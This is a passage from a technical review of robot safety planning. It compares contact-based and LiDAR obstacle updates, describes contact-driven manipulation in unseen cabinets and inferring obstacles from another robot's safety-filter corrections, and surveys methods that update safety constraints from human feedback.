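Chou and colleagues needed 1.4 seconds to update the belief with a LiDAR scan of 30,000 points, but 30 minutes to update it with a contact represented by 300 points. The scan labels each point safe or unsafe, while the contact shows only that at least one point is unsafe, so the solver needs many yes-or-no variables to represent the possible combinations of safe and unsafe points.

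Planning took about another minute in the maze and another 5 to 20 minutes for the arm, so one contact could halt the arm for 35 to 50 minutes. Chou and colleagues estimate that arm planning could take about 15 seconds if the planner calculated in advance what space each motion sweeps through. The update would still take 30 minutes, which rules out this method for tasks where the arm must respond promptly to contact. Contingency plans would not have helped with the box on the lower shelf, because the model didn't include it.

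The LiDAR update is also too slow for continuous fast motion. At 2 units per second, a robot travels 2.8 units during the 1.4-second update, which is more than its sensing range of 2 units. It can still stop safely because the scan shows the obstacle directly and the braking trajectory is ready. It then has to wait for a new plan, which a quadrotor can do by hovering if nothing is moving towards it.

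Contact updates can be much faster if the planner doesn't maintain a consistent set. In *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind*, Saleem, Yuan and Likhachev (2025) use an arm to reach into cabinets it can't see into. After each collision, the arm retracts, records a collision hypothesis set and plans again. A neural network trained on similar cabinets predicts where other obstacles are. The planner penalizes some routes based on these predictions but never forbids them, so a wrong prediction can't permanently rule out a workable route.

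The table gives their simulation results, averaged over 200 random problems.

| Planner | Success, pipes | Time, pipes | Success, shelves | Time, shelves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision sets only | 83% | 347 s | 52% | 322 s |
| Collision sets and neural network | 100% | 200 s | 94% | 148 s |
| Predicted map only, likely obstacles forbidden | 82% | 195 s | 89% | 184 s |

The last planner sometimes failed because a false prediction ruled out the only route. On a real arm, the combined method spent 9 to 11 seconds per task locating contacts, over about four rounds of planning and movement on average. Saleem and colleagues treat collisions as unavoidable, so their method suits tasks in which the arm can touch obstacles without harm.

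### Learning from others during the task

A robot can also learn about an obstacle by watching another robot avoid it. In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues consider two robots carrying furniture together when only one of them knows about an obstacle. That robot has a safety filter, which changes its intended command as little as possible to keep it from approaching the obstacle too quickly. The other robot knows the intended command and compares it with the actual one. The direction of the change shows which way the obstacle lies, and the resulting motion shows how far away it is.

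Suppose a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred 3 units ahead of the robot. The filter's safety margin is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius, and the filter lets this margin fall by at most half per step. The margin is now 8, so after the next step it must be at least 4, which means the robot must be at least √5, or about 2.24, units from the centre. If the robot intended to advance 1.5 units, the filter lets it advance only 0.76. An observer who knows the radius and the filter's rule can calculate the obstacle's centre from these numbers.

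Nguyen and colleagues prove that one such correction uniquely determines an obstacle's centre if the filter is responding only to that obstacle and the robot can control its motion in enough directions. The observer can then locate the obstacle without touching it, but must already know its shape and size.

Some constraints depend on what people want, such as the space around the bartender's customer, so the robot may need human feedback. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) lets an operator describe a forbidden area in words, such as one surrounded by caution tape, and updates the robot's safety controller during operation. *AnySafe* (2025) adapts a safety filter to avoid the situation shown in an image. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) uses the robot's past interactions to adjust personal constraints, such as how much its arm may block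 someone's view.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) is closer to the consistent-set approach. Its method starts with a set of possible constraints and removes some each time a person indicates the direction in which the robot should change its motion. The paper proves an upper limit on the number of corrections needed. The method can also detect that none of the possible constraints fits the corrections, which is the same warning as an empty F.
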